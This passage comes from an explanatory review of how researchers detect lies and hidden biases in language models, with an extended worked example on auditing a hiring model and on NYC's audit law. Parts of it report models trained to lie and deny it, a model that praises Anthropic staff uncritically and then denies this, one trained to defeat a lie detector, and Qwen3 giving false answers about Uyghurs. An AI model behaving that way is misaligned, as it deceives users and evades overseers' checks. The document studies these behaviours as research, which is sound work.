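Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on simple negated sentences, which is a reason to ask what a deception probe has learned. If the dishonest training examples all contain an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the deception. It may also detect role-play, or awkward statements that a model would not normally make. Such a probe would do well on similar examples but miss a model that had learned to deny something without being told to.

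To test for this, Cooney and colleagues first had 31 open-weight models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, lie in response to varied prompts. All four detectors they tried tended to work better on more capable models. They then ran the same detectors on 13 models trained to hide something, including the new gender models. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

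| Detector | Trained liars |
|---|---|
| A separate model that reads the chain of thought | 0.82 |
| A new probe, applied after asking the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| An older probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities | 0.50 and 0.52, in some order |

The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt asked the same underlying models to lie. Those scores were therefore a poor guide to how well the detectors would detect lies that came from training.

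The result from reading the chain of thought is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They had used the chain of thought to confirm that these models were lying, so they selected models whose lies were readable there. Any experiment with known lies has some version of this problem, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect its lies.

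Developers could also train a model to defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training one model to do this, and recommends using a readout from activations only alongside other checks. Training a model against a probe may teach it to pass the probe without making it more honest.

### Falsehoods about persecuted groups

All of these models were trained to lie for experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose developers trained them for public release. Qwen3 usually gives false or evasive answers when asked how Chinese government policy has affected Uyghur traditions, but it sometimes answers correctly. The study has 90 such questions, including some about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests.

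A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the falsehoods. The models occasionally answered correctly, which is good evidence that they have the information. They could also classify their own earlier answers as true or false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well and took less compute to run.

This doesn't quite show that the models represent an answer as false while they are giving it. A model asked to check an answer afterwards is doing a different task, and may use information it didn't use when writing the answer. The detectors may also have done so well partly because they had to identify false answers, whereas Cooney and colleagues' detectors had to identify lies.

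These statements concern checkable facts about what has happened to social groups, such as whether schools restricted the Uyghur language. The experiment doesn't measure whether Qwen3 represents Uyghurs as less trustworthy than other people, or whether it would treat a Uyghur job applicant differently.

### Why attitudes are harder to test

To test whether a model is lying, researchers need to know what it believes. Attitudes come in degrees, unlike the answer to a factual question, which is usually one of two possibilities. Suppose researchers use a model's activations to estimate how good a leader it thinks each applicant is, and identical résumés average 6.9 out of 10 with women's names and 7.1 with men's. If the model says that it rates men and women the same, someone has to decide whether a difference of 0.2 points makes the statement false.

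Even a larger gap wouldn't show that the model was lying, because its activations for Julia and Ben may differ without the model representing that difference. A person who grades essays more harshly when tired can honestly deny it, because no single grade reveals the pattern. A model likewise processes one résumé at a time. For biases of this kind, lack of access to the pattern is a more natural explanation for a denial than lying, unless there is evidence that the model has learned to describe the pattern, as Betley and colleagues' models learned to describe patterns in their own behavior.

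Training a probe for attitudes is also difficult. Researchers can label thousands of factual statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", as true or false, but they don't have correct labels for statements about a model's attitudes. They could instead use a probe trained on facts, such as the locations of cities, but it may not respond sensibly to "I respect everyone equally", which is partly a statement of principle.

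One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained praises work uncritically if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic, gives everyone else balanced feedback, and denies doing this when asked. None of the experiments on lie detectors, activation oracles or secrets described here measures a graded attitude to a social group, but this one comes closest. It combines unequal treatment with a false self-description, though the favoured group is a company's staff and the bias is a rule written out in the model's reasoning.

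Researchers could extend this design to attitudes. They could train a model to rate one group of applicants lower by a known amount and to deny it, then train others with smaller gaps. The correct answer would be a number instead of "male" or "female", and a good method would have to recover the gap's size and direction. Researchers should also include models that have the gap but never learned to deny it, to see whether a detector can tell a lie from a bias the model can't report.

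## How to test a system, and how the cases differ

The studies covered so far measured different things in different models. The table compares what they found in the models' words, decisions and activations, whether intervening on the activations explained the gap, and what access each study needed.

| Study | People affected | Statements or self-descriptions | Decisions or choices | Activations | Intervention on the gap | Access |
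|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Writers of African American English | Favourable to Black people | Harsher on these writers | None | None | Next-word probabilities |
| Bai and colleagues | Women, Black people and others | GPT-4 passed bias tests | Mostly followed stereotypes | Only stand-ins for GPT-4 | None | Prompts |
| Mazeika and colleagues | National populations | No systematic test | GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives above American ones | Probes predicted utilities in Llama | None | Prompts, plus open weights for probes |
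| Karvonen and Marks | Job applicants | Neutral reasons | Favoured Black and female applicants | Directions for race and gender | Closed most of the gap | Prompts, plus open weights for the edit |
| Sun and colleagues | Nobody in particular ("black" and "white") | Rejected stereotypes | Paired "black" with negative words | "Black" resembled a colour | Reduced the pairing | Open weights, base and aligned |
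| Wang and colleagues | Job applicants | None | Favoured women and Black applicants, penalized disabled ones | Matching shifts in late layers | None | Prompts, plus open weights for activations |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Users with work questions | None | Little difference by race or gender, simpler answers for low incomes | Expertise scores differed | Steering changed answers, but nobody tested the gap | Open weights |
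| Cywiński and colleagues | Users | Denied knowing the user's gender | Gave gender-specific advice | Gender was readable | Researchers trained the gap in | Prompts were enough |

The gaps don't all run in the same direction. Two studies count against the explanation that alignment training helps a group when the model can recognize it from a name or label, but leaves old associations alone when the cue is indirect. The résumés in Wang and colleagues' study state disability outright, and the models still penalize it. The colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment are an indirect cue, and they helped Black applicants.

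A tester therefore has to check each group separately and look for gaps in both directions. Wang and colleagues report log ratios of +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black applicants and −0.066 for disabled applicants. The average of the three is +0.044, a mild advantage that hides the disadvantage for disabled applicants. The advantage for women was also larger in better-paid occupations, so a test on one job doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

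Entries in the same row often come from different models, which the table doesn't show. Karvonen and Marks, for example, collected written reasons from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but edited the activations of Gemma and Mistral models. The rows for Mazeika and colleagues and for Sun and colleagues mix models in the same way. Except for the gender models, where researchers created the mismatch themselves, none of these studies traced a mismatch between words and decisions to a representation inside the same model.

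### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a model accepts about half of all applicants, and a tester compares one set of applicants from each group. The number of decisions needed per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists.

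For a 12-point gap, with rates of 56 and 44 percent, this comes to 7.84 × 0.493 / 0.0144, or about 270 decisions per group. A 1-point gap needs about 39,000 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

A finding of "no significant difference" is often weak evidence. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant gaps in hiring with 111 résumés. Gemma-2-2B accepted about half of them, and at that rate a comparison of 111 decisions per group would reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. It could easily miss a gap as large as any that Karvonen and Marks reported. A confidence interval would be much more informative, since intervals of −12 to +14 points and −1 to +1 points are both null results, but only the second rules out a large gap.

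More data won't help if the model gives everyone the same answer. Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their most selective setting because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate. Asking about the same résumé a hundred times doesn't help much either, because it gives a precise estimate only for that résumé.

Pairing reduces the number of decisions needed, because only pairs that split, meaning the two versions of a résumé get different answers, contribute to the gap. If *f* is the share of pairs that split and *d* is the gap, the tester needs roughly 7.84 × *f* / *d*² pairs. In Gao and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 6 percent of pairs split. At that rate, a 1-point gap needs about 4,700 pairs, or 9,400 decisions, instead of 78,000 without pairing.

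The reduction in the number of pairs depends on the model answering the two versions fairly consistently. If its answers were as unrelated as two coin tosses, they would differ in half the pairs, and the formula would give 39,000 pairs again.

### One system from start to finish

Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to decide which call-centre applicants to interview, and wants to know whether the model treats women and men alike. All the results below are invented.

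Before seeing any results, the bank must choose the groups, the cue, the decision and the smallest gap it cares about (3 percentage points), because testing 20 contrasts would produce about one "significant" gap by chance. It then takes 2,000 past applications and makes two versions of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. It uses a hundred names so that the associations of any one name don't determine the result. If the two versions received different decisions in a tenth of the pairs, about 870 pairs would be enough to detect a 3-point gap.

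Next the bank records the model's responses to the claim that women are worse with angry customers. The model rejects the claim in all 50 wordings. The bank then asks the model to predict how often, out of 100 pairs, it would accept only the man and how often only the woman. The model predicts equal numbers.

Testers should count refusals separately. Kumar and colleagues sort replies into refusals, off-topic replies, repetitions of the prompt, answers with a warning, and plain answers, and they score only the last two. When they asked models which of two statements was more plausible, 39.4 percent of replies on average carried a warning, so treating those replies as refusals could have produced a very different score.

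Then the bank runs the 2,000 pairs.

| | Yes to the woman | No to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the man | 800 | 130 |
| No to the man | 70 | 1,000 |

The model accepts 46.5 percent of the men and 43.5 percent of the women, a gap of 3 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.4. McNemar's test, which uses the 200 pairs where the model accepted one person and rejected the other, gives a statistic of 17.4, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. If the bank had ignored the pairing and compared two separate groups of 2,000, the test statistic would have been 1.91, just below the 1.96 required for significance.

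The model's written reasons in the 200 split pairs never mention gender. As a control, the bank swaps one man's name for another. This splits 90 pairs, 47 one way and 43 the other, so much of the splitting among the 200 is ordinary instability. The only evidence of a gender effect is that those 200 splits favor one gender more often than the other.

So far the bank has only used prompts. It now finds a gender direction using a separate set of short texts instead of the applications, as Karvonen and Marks did. A probe along this direction identifies the gender of the name in 97 percent of the applications, while one trained on random labels does no better than chance. The model's internal representations therefore contain information about gender, but the model may not be using it.

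To find out, the bank sets the projection to the midpoint between the groups and runs every pair again. Now 52 pairs favour the man and 48 the woman, a gap of 0.2 points. When the bank instead erases 20 random directions, one at a time, the gap stays between 2.5 and 3.4 points. The overall acceptance rate stays near 45 percent and the model's score on a general exam barely changes, so the edit has not simply damaged the model.

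Finally, the bank repeats the test under other conditions. These should include running it with reasoning on and off, because Apsel and Jones found that this changed the scores of some models but not others.

| Setting | Gap in favour of men | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| With the bank's real job advertisement | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| No names, but a women's or men's football club | 2.1 | 1.8 |
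| With reasoning before the answer | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The model's answers reject the stereotype and predict equal treatment, but its decisions favour men, and more strongly with the prompt the bank would use in practice. When names signal gender, most of the gap between men and women depends on the direction the bank erased, or on something that overlaps with it.

The football result doesn't fit, because the edit barely changes that gap. Either the model represents gender differently when the cue is a club, or it is responding to something about the clubs other than gender. The bank could repeat the test with choirs. Until it knows more, it shouldn't rely on the edit to make anonymous applications fair. It shouldn't rely on reasoning either, because Karvonen and Marks report that reasoning removed the measurable bias in commercial models, but that the bias returned when they added an instruction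 to select strictly.

These results don't show that the model represents women as less competent. The bank erased the model's representation of gender, and a model can favour men without representing them as more able. To test for that, the bank would need to find a direction for competence, check whether the paired applications differ along it, and see whether erasing it also closes the gap.

The model wrongly predicted equal treatment. Either it lied, it had no access to the information, or the measurement was faulty. Lack of access seems most likely, because the model handles one application at a time.

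If the edit had left the gap at 3 points, the bank would have established a bias without finding its source. If the decisions had been equal, with a narrow confidence interval, and only the projections had differed, the bank would have had a reason to test other tasks but no evidence of unfair treatment in this one.

### What outsiders can test

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can carry out every step before the edit except measuring activations. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of their word association study, uses tests designed for this situation. The models declined about 20 percent of the decision prompts. At that rate, getting 270 usable answers per group requires about 340 prompts per group. It also helps to check whether the models refuse more often for one group.

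Some tests that don't use activations still need more than ordinary chat access. Hofmann and colleagues' method uses next-word probabilities, which a company may reveal only in part. One of the best methods for uncovering the secret in the gender models has the model continue a half-written user message. Cywiński and colleagues class this as non-standard access, and they wrote in 2025 that outside auditors could generally test unreleased models only through inputs and outputs.

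Outsiders can thus show that a closed model's words and decisions diverge, but not which representation is responsible. Running the internal steps on an open-weight model is a poor substitute, because even two Gemma models from the same developer ranked groups differently in Fuentes and Mueller's study.

An employer has one advantage over the developer, which is access to the real prompts, advertisements and applications. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that these details can affect whether a gap appears.

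Developers can measure activations in their own closed models, but none of the evidence in the table comes from such measurements. Marks works at Anthropic, but the study with Karvonen tested Claude only through prompts. The models it edited were from Google and Mistral. A developer could publish the gap between groups before and after an edit, along with the controls, without releasing the model's weights.

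### What audit rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and the results are public. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the city's Public Advocate, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

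An independent auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group that the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. For the imaginary bank, the ratio would be 43.5 / 46.5, or 0.94. The rule requires the employer to publish these ratios but sets no minimum.

The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The audit compares people by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. It doesn't cover disability, so it wouldn't show the penalty that Wang and colleagues found.

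The biggest difference from the procedure above is that an auditor must normally use records of real applicants. The auditor may use test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. An employer with three years of sufficient records may not rely on test data. Paired applications count as test data under the rule's definition, so the bank's experiment could not replace the required audit.

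Real records show how the tool treated actual applicants, including any effects of cues that no tester thought to vary. But a difference in selection rates may reflect different qualifications, and equal rates can hide a bias if one group was better qualified.

The rule's example also shows how imprecise these audits can be. In it, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. The selection rate for men is 1 percentage point higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in women's favour to about 5 points in men's. The rule doesn't require the employer to publish an interval.

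When a group is small, a single decision can change its ratio a lot. The lowest ratio in that example, 0.789, is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, but the published summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for each of those groups.

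DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in handling complaints. This may be changing, as the law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

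The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, but the resulting duties will not apply to them until December 2027 under an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Wang and colleagues point out that both laws focus on aggregate discrimination against protected groups. They add that a minority of employers accounts for much of the discrimination by humans, so regulators can deal with it firm by firm. The patterns in their study, however, appeared in models from every developer they tested. A 3-point gap could therefore recur at hundreds of companies and still be too small for any one company's audit to detect. With as many applicants as in the New York example, an audit would reliably detect only gaps of about 5.5 points or more. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool,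 which would make a shared 3-point gap much easier to find.
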